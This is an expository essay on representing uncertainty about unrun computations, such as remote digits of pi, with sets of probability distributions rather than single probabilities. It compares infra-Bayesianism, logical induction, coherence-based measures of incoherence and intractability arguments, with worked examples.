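# Treating logical and computational uncertainty as Knightian uncertainty

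## What is an agent uncertain about when it cannot run a computation?

Computational uncertainty is uncertainty about the output of a fully specified program that one has not run or cannot run. It is a case of logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists usually express such uncertainty with probabilities. A smaller line of work, chiefly Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism, treats it as Knightian uncertainty, the kind for which an agent has no single probability distribution.

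Suppose an agent has a correct program that prints the decimal digits of π in order. It has an hour to make a choice whose payoff depends on whether the 10^100th digit is even. At a billion digits a second, the program would take roughly 3 × 10^83 years to reach that digit. The agent understands every line of the program, has no doubts about the machine, and knows every physical fact that bears on the choice, but it still does not know whether the digit is even.

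*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire to distinguish this condition from ordinary ignorance. An observer who knows the computer's algorithm can be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss the observer did not see. This uncertainty is empirical, and the observer has to look at the coin to resolve it. The observer can also be unsure because the computer calculates the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π and the observer has not done the calculation. Thinking alone can settle that question. Most practical problems involve both kinds of uncertainty. The agent with the hour to decide faces only the second kind, and an hour is not enough time to resolve it by thinking.

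Standard probability theory cannot represent this state of mind. It treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and assigns probability 1 to the set of all worlds and 0 to the empty set. But a digit of π is the same in every possible world. If the 10^100th digit is even, then "the digit is even" holds in every world and "the digit is odd" holds in none, so their probabilities must be 1 and 0, with no intermediate values allowed.

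Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same result through implication. If A implies B, the laws of probability require that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose φ is true. Then φ is a theorem of arithmetic, and every statement implies a theorem, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. This argument assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) traces this assumption to another, that the reasoner has unlimited computing power.

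A logically omniscient reasoner also has nothing to gain from running the program. Bayesian learning replaces the probability of X with its probability given the evidence E, which is Pr(X and E) divided by Pr(E). When E is a theorem, Pr(E) is already 1, so learning E changes none of the reasoner's beliefs. The agent in the example, however, would gain a good deal from learning the true digit.

One repair is to require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only after the agent has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ian Hacking and Paul Christiano with versions of this repair, and trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. The repair allows the agent to be ignorant of the digit, but doesn't settle what it should believe about the digit in the meantime.

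### Three kinds of unknown mathematical fact

A long program is only one source of mathematical ignorance, and it differs from two others in ways that matter for what follows.

An agent may have a program that is certain to stop with the right answer and lack only the time or memory to run it. An eavesdropper who has intercepted an encrypted message is in this position, because they could in principle try every key.

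An open conjecture is less tractable. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, and nobody has proved or refuted it. A machine could search through all proofs from the accepted axioms, and it would eventually find a proof or a refutation if one exists. Nobody knows whether either exists, so the search might never end. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives the example of a narrower statement, that the conjecture has a proof of less than a gigabyte. There are finitely many texts of that size, so a program could settle this statement by checking them all, although it would take too long to run. Such a finite search may not settle the conjecture itself.

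An agent may also be uncertain about sentences that the axioms leave undecided. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. The standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, neither prove nor refute it, so no amount of computing from them will settle it. Even a logically omniscient reasoner may therefore give it a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which standard probability theory does not allow for a claim about a digit of π.

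The long program is the main case from here on. It has an answer, and someone with a bigger computer could check afterwards how well the agent chose. This is also the case which the formal theory fits, because the theory starts from a list of programs that each have an output.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and sets of distributions

The alternative to a single probability comes from economics and statistics. Economists speak of "risk" when they know the probabilities and "uncertainty" when they do not, a distinction they trace to Frank Knight. Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, warns that physicists instead use "uncertainty" for known probabilities and "ambiguity" for unknown ones. Decision theorists use "ambiguity" as a synonym for Knightian uncertainty, a usage that Hosni (2012), in *Towards a Bayesian Theory of Second-Order Uncertainty*, attributes to Daniel Ellsberg's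 1961 work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an urn problem of Ellsberg's that involves both risk and ambiguity. The urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A bet on red is risky because its probability of winning is known to be 1/3. A bet on blue is ambiguous because its probability of winning could be anything from 0 (if all sixty are yellow) to 2/3 (if all sixty are blue).

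We can represent the second condition by the set of all probability distributions that fit what the agent knows. For the urn, these distributions give red a probability of exactly 1/3 and divide the remaining 2/3 in any way between blue and yellow. This is a credal set, defined in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) as a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. Kosoy and Pathak credit the name to the philosopher Isaac Levi and the general theory to the statistician Peter Walley. The encyclopedia compares the agent's belief to the joint state of a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion.

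A set of distributions is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, and closed if it contains its boundary. Neither condition restricts the agent's choices. Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that adding all the averages and the boundary to any set of distributions leaves the worst case for every decision unchanged.

That worst case is the lower expectation. Let K be the credal set and f a quantity whose value f(ω) depends on which state ω is the true one. Each distribution P in K gives f an ordinary expected value, the sum of P(ω)f(ω) over all the states. The lower expectation is the smallest of these:

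$$\underline{E}_K[f] = \min_{P \in K} \sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\, f(\omega)$$

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose lower expectation is highest. If r(a, ω) is the reward for action a in state ω, the agent picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \min_{P \in K}\ \sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\, r(a, \omega)$$

Each bet on the urn pays 1 if it wins and nothing otherwise. A bet on red has a lower expectation of 1/3, since all the distributions agree about red. A bet on blue has a lower expectation of 0, which comes from the distribution where all sixty non-red marbles are yellow. So a maximin agent prefers red to blue. It also prefers "blue or yellow", with a lower expectation of 2/3, to "red or yellow", with a lower expectation of 1/3. That 1/3 comes from the distribution where all sixty non-red marbles are blue. The agent therefore finds the worst distribution separately for each bet, rather than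 using the same one for all of them.

The formula has the form of a game against an opponent who sees the agent's choice and then picks the worst distribution for the agent. Kosoy describes this opponent as a mathematical device for expressing caution about the part of the uncertainty that the agent cannot quantify, and warns against taking it literally.

When K contains a single distribution, the minimum is taken over that distribution alone, so maximin is the same as maximising expected reward. This makes ordinary Bayesian decision-making a special case of maximin. People who disagree about the digit of π are therefore disagreeing about how large K should be.

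### Three credal sets for one digit

For a question with two answers, a credal set is a closed interval of probabilities. The agent might adopt any of the following three for "the 10^100th digit is even". With any of them, the agent is not logically omniscient, because each contains distributions that assign positive probability to an output the program does not produce.

The narrowest set contains only the value 0.5. An agent with this set treats the digit as it would treat the toss of a fair coin, and the lower expectation of a unit payoff is 0.5 whether the payoff comes on even or on odd. The value represents the two answers as equally likely but does not show the grounds for that judgement. Hosni quotes the economist David Schmeidler, who observes that when the information about two complementary events is symmetric, each gets 1/2, "independent of whether the symmetric information is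 meager or abundant". An agent that had studied a trillion earlier digits and one that had seen none could both assign 0.5.

The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 is a weaker commitment than a single probability. An agent with this set rules out any probability below 0.4 or above 0.6 and does not choose among the rest. It does not treat 0.5 as likelier than 0.41, because that would require a distribution over the interval, and averaging with that distribution would produce a single number again. The lower expectation of a unit payoff on even is 0.4. It is also 0.4 for a unit payoff on odd, because the probability of odd is lowest, at 1 − 0.6, when the probability of even is highest. The two add up to 0.8, which is less than 1 by the width of the interval, and this difference measures how much the agent has left open.

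For the urn, this interval can be read roughly as a margin of error around a true chance, because the urn contains a definite number of blue marbles. But a digit of π is either even or odd, so it has no unknown intermediate chance, such as 0.47, for the interval to estimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walley stressed the difference between a correct but unknown probability and a belief that is itself indeterminate, and only the indeterminate belief makes sense for the digit.

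An agent that assigns the whole interval from 0 to 1 to the digit being even claims only that the digit is even or odd. Its lower expectation for a unit payoff is 0 whether it bets on even or odd. This differs from judging the two equally likely, and Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, defended it as a considered position. An agent may know clearly what it believes and still judge that any definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on its evidence.

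Of the three intervals, only the widest, from 0 to 1, contains the correct probability. The digit is fixed, so the correct probability of "even" is either 0 or 1, and both values lie outside the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that if the real environment lies somewhere inside the set, the agent is sure of at least its lower expectation. An agent that prefers a narrower set for a single digit lacks that guarantee and needs some other justification, such as the frequency of even digits over a long run of similar questions.

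### The proposal and its rivals

Under this proposal, an agent that cannot run a program should describe what it knows about the output with a credal set over the possible outputs, and then choose the action with the highest lower expectation.

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) formalises this idea. It takes a finite list of programs and a finite alphabet of outputs, and defines Γ as the set of all ways to assign one output to every program. Each element of Γ is a computational universe. In one universe the program for the 10^100th digit returns a 4, and in another it returns a 7. The agent is uncertain about which universe is the actual one. Total ignorance over a group of universes is represented by the set of all probability distributions over that group, just as the interval from 0 to 1 represents total ignorance about the digit's parity. Kosoy and Appel use losses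 instead of rewards, so their agent minimises the largest expected loss. This gives the same decisions as maximin, which maximises the smallest expected reward.

Infra-Bayesianism involves slightly more than plain credal sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) notes that the theory's basic objects pair a probabilistic component with an added constant. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy says that infra-Bayesianism addresses logical uncertainty "to some extent", and does better when the agent also has a computer on which it can try out programs.

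Two other approaches compete with this one. Logical induction, developed by Garrabrant and colleagues, gives every sentence a single probability and revises it over time, so that no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits at bounded risk by betting against those probabilities. Theories of bounded reasoners weigh the benefits of computation against the resources it uses to determine how much is worth doing. Some of these theories still model the output of an unfinished computation with an ordinary probability, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) observes of Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's work.

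## Why might a single probability be the wrong way to express this uncertainty?

A single probability is the usual way to express uncertainty about the output of an unfinished computation. Statisticians, researchers who study human decisions, and Kosoy have each argued against using one. Only Kosoy presents her argument as one for credal sets, and all three arguments face serious replies.

### Savage's challenge

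The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the best-known foundation for expected-utility theory, described a problem with the theory in 1967. To comply fully with it, a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

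Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, trace the difficulty to a betting game that Bruno de Finetti used to define coherence. A Bookie announces a number p(X), called a prevision, for each uncertain quantity X. A Gambler then picks a stake α, which can be positive or negative, and in state ω the Bookie receives

$$\alpha\,[X(\omega) - p(X)]$$

while the Gambler receives the opposite amount. If X is 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, then p(X) is the price at which the Bookie will either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. The previsions are incoherent if some choice of stakes makes the Bookie lose in every state. De Finetti proved that the Bookie avoids this exactly when all the previsions are expected values under one probability distribution.

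The argument against a single probability assumes that a rational agent's previsions are coherent. The sixth decimal digit of π is 2 in every state, so the only coherent prevision for it is 2. But an agent that has not computed the digit has no grounds for announcing 2 rather than some other number, so no coherent prevision expresses its uncertainty. The same is true of the 10^100th digit. Suppose the Bookie announces 0.5 for "even". If the digit is even, a Gambler who buys a ticket gains 0.5 in every state, and if it is odd, a Gambler who sells one gains 0.5 in every state. De Finetti's definition therefore makes 0.5 incoherent, even though a Gambler who has not computed the digit either would not know whether to buy or sell.

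One response is to relax the closure conditions, the rules about which other events must have probabilities once some do. In standard theory, if A and B have probabilities, so do "not A" and "A and B", and logically equivalent statements count as the same event. Garber (1983) recognised only the logical relations that come from words like "and" and "not". Gaifman (2004) restricted the rules of entailment so that equivalent statements could have different probabilities, and Hacking (1967) let the agent choose its own space of possibilities. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that an agent's actual ignorance need not match any fixed set of weakened rules. Hacking's version avoids that objection, but they ask what remains of the distinction between coherent and incoherent if each agent chooses its own space. They also object that none of these proposals includes a theory of how the agent should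 make decisions.

I. J. Good imagined an assistant, the Statistician's Stooge, who knows more than the Statistician and passes on only part of it. Seidenfeld and colleagues apply this idea to π. A circle of radius √2 has area 2π, and the square inside it with corners at (±1, ±1) has area 4, so a random point in the circle lands in the square with probability 2/π. A Statistician who knows only that π begins 3.14159 cannot work out the fifth decimal digit of that probability, so cannot tell whether a bet at odds of .63662 to .36338 is favourable.

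The Stooge draws 10^16 random points and reports only how many landed in a certain region, without mentioning that the region is the inscribed square. The Statistician can treat θ, the chance of landing there, as an ordinary unknown quantity and coherently start from a uniform distribution over it. If the fraction that lands there is 0.63661977236, she ends up more than 99.9% sure that θ is between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge, who knows that θ is 2/π, can convert her result into a probability of at least 0.999 that the sixth digit of π is 2. But to design a suitable replacement for the digit, somebody has to know exactly which mathematical facts the Statistician is overlooking, and Seidenfeld and colleagues see no clear way for her to do this.

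Their own proposal concedes that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent, and measures how incoherent it is. Rounding a probability distribution to two decimal places can expose the Bookie to a sure loss, and so can rounding it to ten, but the two errors are hardly equally bad. They divide the Gambler's guaranteed gain by an "escrow", the amount that the players have at risk:

$$H = \frac{\text{guaranteed gain to the Gambler}}{\text{escrow}}$$

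In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) calculate the rate of guaranteed loss or profit from incoherent prices from the Gambler's viewpoint, the Bookie's and a neutral one. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and the Bookie will buy tickets on them for 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, each paying 1 if its outcome happens. A Gambler who sells one of each collects 1.5 and pays out exactly 1. The Bookie loses 0.5 of the 1.5 at risk, a rate of 1/3. If the Gambler sells only the tickets priced at 0.6 and 0.7, he collects 1.3 and pays out at most 1, so he gains at least 0.3. He risks 0.4 on one ticket and 0.3 on the other, so his rate of profit is at least 3/7.

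On the neutral measure, the escrow for a single bet is the size of the stake, and the incoherence of a prevision for a mathematical constant is its distance from the true value. Computation can reduce that distance. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that a Bookie whose previsions are already incoherent can keep using Bayes' rule without raising the rate of incoherence. Given independent samples and some regularity conditions, the Bookie's opinions also converge on the truth, and the neutral rate of incoherence falls to zero. The Statistician therefore doesn't need the Stooge, because she can know that θ is 2/π, still start from the uniform distribution, and learn the digit from the random points.

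This is the best reply to the coherence argument, because it lets the agent keep a single number and still explains how the agent learns by computing. But it doesn't help with very remote digits. Each further digit of π requires about a hundred times as many random points, so the 10^100th digit would require about 10^(2 × 10^100) points.

The link between this work and imprecise probability is narrow. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, define their rates of incoherence for a Bookie who announces a highest buying price and a lowest selling price for each ticket. These prices are lower and upper probabilities, and C. A. B. Smith showed in 1961 that the Gambler has no sure gain if they are the smallest and largest probabilities in a convex set of coherent distributions. A convex set also describes the Gambler's best strategy.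 If the Bookie sells tickets on three exclusive outcomes at 0.3 each, the Gambler should buy all three for 0.9 and collect 1. That is also the best strategy for someone whose credal set contains every distribution that gives each outcome at least 0.3. Schervish and colleagues call such a set an ε-contamination model. Each distribution in it mixes a fixed distribution, with weight 1 − ε, and an arbitrary one, with weight ε (here 0.1). The set represents the Gambler who exploits the incoherence, not the beliefs of the incoherent Bookie.

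A second price does not generally make the Bookie coherent about π either. Suppose the Bookie's interval for "the 10^100th digit is even" runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The Gambler buys at 0.6 if the digit is even and sells at 0.4 if it is odd, and is certain to gain 0.4 in either case. The neutral rate of incoherence is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for a Bookie whose only price is 0.5. Only the interval from 0 to 1 brings the rate to zero whether the digit is even or odd, and a Bookie with that interval never makes a bet that could win or lose anything. Taken strictly, then, the coherence argument supports complete abstention but not the narrower intervals.

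### The cost of maximising expected utility

Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, object to Savage's theory on the grounds of what it would cost to comply with it. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility under a single probability distribution. Their argument against applying this to real agents runs as follows:

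1. Savage's theorem applies only to an agent that can rank all the acts available to it and so identify the best one.
2. In many ordinary decisions, finding the best act is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is sure to find it in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.
3. Neither people nor computers can be expected to overcome that difficulty.

They conclude that most decision-makers lack the complete preferences from which Savage derives probabilities.

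Bossaerts and colleagues' main example of an NP-hard decision is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable collection of items that stays under a weight limit. Ten items already give 1,024 possible collections. Bossaerts and colleagues say ranking these could take up to 102,247,563 comparisons, but their formula gives the number of possible rankings of ten things, with ties allowed. Comparing every pair of collections takes 523,776 comparisons. A computer can easily do that many, though the number of collections doubles with every item added.

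Defenders of Savage usually answer that the theory describes agents who choose *as if* they maximised expected utility, not what those agents compute. Bossaerts and colleagues call this a false defence, because anyone whose choices always match the solution to an intractable problem has solved it, which means the problem was not intractable.

They cite a 2016 experiment by Murawski and Bossaerts as evidence that the difficulty affects people. Participants worked on knapsack problems with ten to twelve items, on a screen that added up values and weights for them. They had five minutes for each problem and almost never used all of it, and their pay depended on how close they came to the best solution. The experimenters graded each problem with a number called Sahni-k. At k = 0, a "greedy" procedure that always takes the remaining item with the highest value per unit of weight finds the best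 collection. At k = 4, a solver has to try every combination of four items and fill the rest of the knapsack greedily each time. About 77% of participants found the best collection when k was 0, and about 7% when k was 4, even though they put more effort into the harder problems.

These results show that people often miss the best option when it is hard to compute. They are weaker evidence against the claim that people *approximately* maximise expected utility, because the success rate counts a near miss as a failure. Bossaerts and colleagues answer that many problems are as hard to approximate as they are to solve. But the knapsack problem is easier to approximate, since fast algorithms can come within any chosen fraction of the best value.

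Their separate argument about learning bears more directly on computational uncertainty. They compare two sets of ten securities that each pay $1 or nothing. In one set, chance decides which securities pay, and for thirty rounds the investor sees a signal about each security that is right 70% of the time. Bayesian updating quickly separates the good securities from the bad. In the other set, a security pays if the matching item belongs to the best solution of a knapsack problem with a weight limit of 265. The best solution has three items, worth 375 and weighing exactly 265. The greedy procedure selects five items worth 322, and adding the lightest remaining item would exceed the limit by one unit.

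In the knapsack case, the investor repeatedly fills the knapsack at random, compares the result with the best found so far, and shifts their beliefs towards the items in the better one. After thirty rounds, these beliefs are still swinging between high and low. Bossaerts and colleagues say that thirty random draws have about a 5% chance of including the best solution, and that about 400 draws would raise this to 95%. But there are only 82 ways to fill the knapsack, and with a 1 in 82 chance per draw, the correct figures are about 31% and 245 draws. Listing all 82 would still be quicker than drawing at random.

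The best reply is that this example shows only that random sampling is a poor way to solve a knapsack problem. An agent can assign a probability to each possible solution and still use an efficient search algorithm to decide what to compute next, revising the probabilities as it rules out solutions. The example's updating rule is also crude, because it doesn't account for how likely each sample would be if a given solution were the best.

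Bossaerts and colleagues call for richer representations of knowledge, including objects, algebraic structure, causes and counterfactuals, rather than for sets of distributions. They list the preferences of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who gave maximin over a set of distributions its standard axioms, among the theories that still assume the agent chooses optimally. Their argument from intractability also applies to maximin, which is in general at least as hard to compute as expected-utility maximisation because it includes the latter as a special case.

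### Hypotheses smaller than the world

Kosoy argues that a bounded agent has to evaluate many hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent itself does. In an earlier interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP, Kosoy concludes that the agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. The world contains the agent and much else, so none of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. But the theorems that guarantee a Bayesian's predictions converge on the truth assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses. Kosoy describes Bayesian agents as having a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple, because they assign all their probability to computationally simple hypotheses.

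One might hope that such an agent would at least learn the parts of the world that it can model. Kosoy's example of an endless sequence of bits shows how this can fail. The even bits follow a rule that is among the agent's hypotheses, while the odd bits behave in a way that none of its hypotheses captures. They might, for instance, be the outputs of programs that the agent can't afford to run. Suppose the agent starts with equal confidence in two hypotheses, A and B, and the bits behave as in the last row:

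| | Chance that an even bit is 0 | Chance that an odd bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual frequency | 1 | 0.9 |

Hypothesis A is exactly right about the even bits, and each one doubles the odds in its favour. But A is badly wrong about the odd bits. Each odd bit that is a 1 divides the odds on A by five, and each that is a 0 multiplies them by 1.8. After ten even bits and ten odd bits, nine of which are 1s, the odds on A against B are

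$$2^{10} \times 0.2^{9} \times 1.8 \approx 0.0009$$

The agent is now almost certain of B. It gives the next even bit about a 0.5 probability of being 0, even though all ten even bits so far have been 0. More data will only make it surer of B.

The failure depends on how the prior links the odd and even bits. If A and B made the same prediction about the odd bits, those bits would cancel out of the odds between A and B, and the agent would soon settle on A. Misspecification can therefore spoil what an agent learns about the even bits, but does not always.

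Kosoy addresses this by making each hypothesis a convex set of probability distributions. "All the even bits are 0" becomes the set of all distributions in which every even bit is 0 with certainty and the odd bits are unconstrained. No sequence of odd bits counts against this hypothesis, because the set contains distributions that predict it. The agent has a prior over many such sets. If the true environment lies in one of them, the agent can learn this and exploit it.

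Filan asks in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* what would be lost by averaging over the set. Kosoy points out that it is unclear how to average over a set with infinitely many dimensions. More seriously, any average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd bits. If the average treats them as tosses of a fair coin, for example, it gives probability 1 to half of them being 1s in the long run and probability 0 to a third of them being 1s. If a third of them are in fact 1s, the average has ruled out the true environment, and the Bayesian guarantees no longer apply. The set still contains that environment, so its lower expectation is still a guarantee.

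The best reply comes from research on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that a normalised version of this method detects any computable pattern within an otherwise unstructured sequence. Roughly, a program that computes the even bits from a rule and stores only the odd ones is shorter than a program that stores every bit, so it gets more weight. This intuition is not fully reliable, because the paper also shows that the unnormalised version can miss very simple patterns. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) extends the positive result to random patterns, for a predictor with access to a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. The proof describes a pattern by assigning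 an exact probability to each bit the pattern covers and the interval [0, 1] to every other bit. Kosoy's hypotheses are of this kind, so the result shows a single probabilistic predictor learning such a hypothesis.

The learning can be slow. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) compare these patterns with sequences that are computable throughout. If a wholly computable sequence has a description of k bits, the predictor's errors add up to at most about k ln 2. For some patterns inside an arbitrary sequence, the total grows without limit. The sum of the squared errors is still finite, but the proven bound on it is exponential in the length of the program for the pattern. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so these theorems give no guarantee for a bounded agent with a short list of hypotheses like A and B.

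Kosoy's earlier paper, *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), also separates the hypotheses from the forecast. It takes a countable list of incomplete hypotheses, which constrain some features of the world and leave the rest open, and represents each as a convex set. The forecasts are ordinary probabilities, and they converge to every true hypothesis on the list, so a single distribution can be enough to predict the even bits. The case for keeping the set is stronger when the agent has to act, because a forecaster that has learned to predict the even bits still assigns probabilities to the odd ones. An agent that bets on the odd bits using those probabilities has no guarantee about what it will earn.

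### Do sets remove logical omniscience?

They do not do so by themselves. Suppose every distribution in a credal set K respects all of logic, so that it gives positive probability only to worlds in which every theorem is true. Let T be any theorem. Then every P in K gives T a probability of 1, and

$$\min_{P \in K} P(T) = \max_{P \in K} P(T) = 1$$

An agent with this set is as logically omniscient as an agent with a single distribution. If the 10^100th digit of π is even, the agent's probability interval for "even" is [1, 1], however many distributions K contains and however much they differ on empirical questions. The set can represent ignorance of the digit only if at least one distribution gives positive probability to a mathematically impossible answer.

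The agent therefore has to treat any output as possible for a program it has not run, as in Kosoy and Appel's computational universes. This relaxes the rules of logic, much as Garber and Gaifman did, and raises the same question of which logical relations the agent must respect before proving them. Relaxing them would also let an agent with a single distribution be unsure of the digit.

Suppose two programs compute the 10^100th digit of π by different methods, and the agent does not yet know that they are equivalent. It can bet that their outputs are both even or both odd. If the agent's credal set contains every distribution over the possible outputs, the lower expectation of a unit payoff is 0, because the set includes distributions under which the bet is sure to lose. When the agent proves that the programs are equivalent, it learns something just by thinking, as Savage wanted, and it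 discards every distribution that gives the outputs any chance of differing. The lower expectation of the bet then rises to 1, while that of a bet that the digit is even stays at 0.

An agent with a single uniform distribution over the outputs can learn the same thing. The proof raises its probability that the outputs match in parity from 0.5 to 1 and leaves its probability for "even" at 0.5. But the initial 0.5 for a match came from treating the two programs as independent, which the agent had no reason to believe and which was false. The agent with the credal set did not have to assume anything about how the programs were related.

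## How can a set of distributions describe the outputs of programs?

In Kosoy and Appel's notation, R is the finite list of programs, Σ is the finite alphabet of outputs, and a computational universe y gives program r the output y(r). The set of all computational universes is then

$$\Gamma = \Sigma^R$$

Two programs that each return 0 or 1 give four universes: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Ten programs that each return a decimal digit give ten billion. If all the programs eventually stop, one universe is correct and the others are mathematically impossible, but an agent that has not run the programs can't tell which one is correct.

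A program with a long output can go on the list as several programs that each return one symbol. Programs that never stop have no output, but Kosoy explains on AXRP that she and Appel assign them one anyway. The agent will never see evidence about this fictitious output, so it can stay uncertain about it without being harmed by it.

Open conjectures are harder to represent in Γ. When Filan raises the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a certain function, Kosoy replies that a program can only check finite approximations. Γ can therefore include whether there is a counterexample among the first billion zeros, but it cannot include the conjecture itself.

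Kosoy and Appel write total ignorance about the programs as ⊤ with the subscript Γ. This set of all distributions on Γ includes one that puts all its probability on the worst universe for the agent, so the lower expectation of a payoff f is its smallest value:

$$\underline{E}_{\top_\Gamma}[f] = \min_{y \in \Gamma} f(y)$$

When the agent learns that program r returned i, it removes every universe in which y(r) is something else. Suppose there are two programs, and an agent in total ignorance learns that the first returned 0. Universes 00 and 01 remain, and the agent is as ignorant of the second program as before. An agent in total ignorance can run any number of programs without learning about the ones it has not run. If the agent had instead started with the set of all distributions on {00, 11}, the same result would have left only 00, and the agent would have learned both outputs from one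 run.

The agent can use the same operation to reason about what would happen if a program returned 0. It keeps only the distributions in the set that give the other outputs zero probability. Kosoy calls this the basic building block of the theory's counterfactuals.

### One program and one physical bit

Programs usually matter to an agent because something in the world depends on their outputs. A hypothesis in Kosoy and Appel's theory is therefore a credal set over pairs consisting of a computational universe and a state of the physical world. The set of physical states is Φ, and a state can be an entire history of the world. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one hypothesis can describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of tables and chairs.

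Kosoy gives the example of a computer screen that will show a program's output. Before the program finishes, the agent doesn't know the output or which number will appear on the screen, but it knows that the two will be the same. She calls this connection entanglement, though it has nothing to do with quantum mechanics.

The smallest example has one program that returns 0 or 1 and one physical bit. Write the output first, so that 01 means the program returns 0 and the bit is 1. The hypothesis "the bit equals the output" is the set of all distributions on {00, 11}, and "the bit differs from the output" is the set of all distributions on {01, 10}:

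$$K_{=} = \{P : P(11) = p,\ P(00) = 1-p,\ 0 \le p \le 1\}$$

$$K_{\neq} = \{P : P(10) = q,\ P(01) = 1-q,\ 0 \le q \le 1\}$$

An equal mixture of the two contains every distribution that we can make by taking one member of each set and averaging them. The probabilities under each set are:

| | Output is 1 | Bit is 1 | Bit equals output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit equals output | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
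| Bit differs from output | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Equal mixture | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Total ignorance | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Each of the two hypotheses makes the relation between the output and the bit certain but gives no information about either one separately. A single distribution could also make the relation certain, for instance by giving 00 and 11 a probability of 1/2 each, but it would have to assign a definite probability to each possible output.

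Under either hypothesis, an agent that looks at the bit can work out the output, but under the mixture it may learn nothing from the bit. The mixture contains a distribution in which the program returns 0 and the bit is a fair coin (p = q = 0), and another in which the program returns 1 and the bit is a fair coin (p = q = 1). If the agent wins 1 for guessing the output after seeing the bit, it can guarantee 1 under either hypothesis but only 1/2 under the mixture.

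Part of that loss is just the agent's uncertainty about which relation holds. But the bit encodes the output under both relations, and the mixture no longer implies that it does. This matters for the bridge transform, which Kosoy and Appel use to infer which programs the physical world is running. They therefore apply the transform to each hypothesis separately and then mix the results. They prove that mixing first does no harm when the hypotheses have no physical states in common, because one can then tell from each state which hypothesis it came from.

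### Why the agent has a prior over hypotheses

An agent in total ignorance about all four pairs has a lower expectation of 0 for any bet on the output, the bit or the relation between them. It has no reason to prefer one bet to another. People sometimes take infra-Bayesian agents to begin in this condition and gradually work their way out, and Kosoy has corrected this reading. The agent begins with ordinary probabilities over a list of hypotheses. If hypothesis K_i has prior probability ζ_i, the value of an action a is

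$$V(a) = \sum_i \zeta_i \min_{P \in K_i} E_P[r(a)]$$

where E_P[r(a)] is the expected reward of a under the distribution P.

Suppose the agent gives probability 0.6 to "the bit equals the output", 0.3 to "the bit differs from the output" and 0.1 to total ignorance. It will see the bit and then guess the output, winning a prize of 1 if it is right. Guessing the same value as the bit is worth 0.6, and guessing the opposite is worth 0.3. Always guessing 0 is worth nothing, because each hypothesis allows the output to be 1.

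Total ignorance adds zero to all three values, so it doesn't affect which guess the agent makes. Appel points out that this holds for any hypothesis under which all available actions have the same lower expectation. So an agent that gives some probability to "disaster strikes whatever I do" can ignore that possibility when it plans.

The hypothesis of total ignorance does matter if one option is a sure payment. A payment of 0.65 is worth 0.65 under every hypothesis, so the agent prefers it to a guess worth 0.6. If the agent dropped total ignorance and rescaled the other two probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3, the guess would be worth about 0.67 and the agent would refuse the payment.

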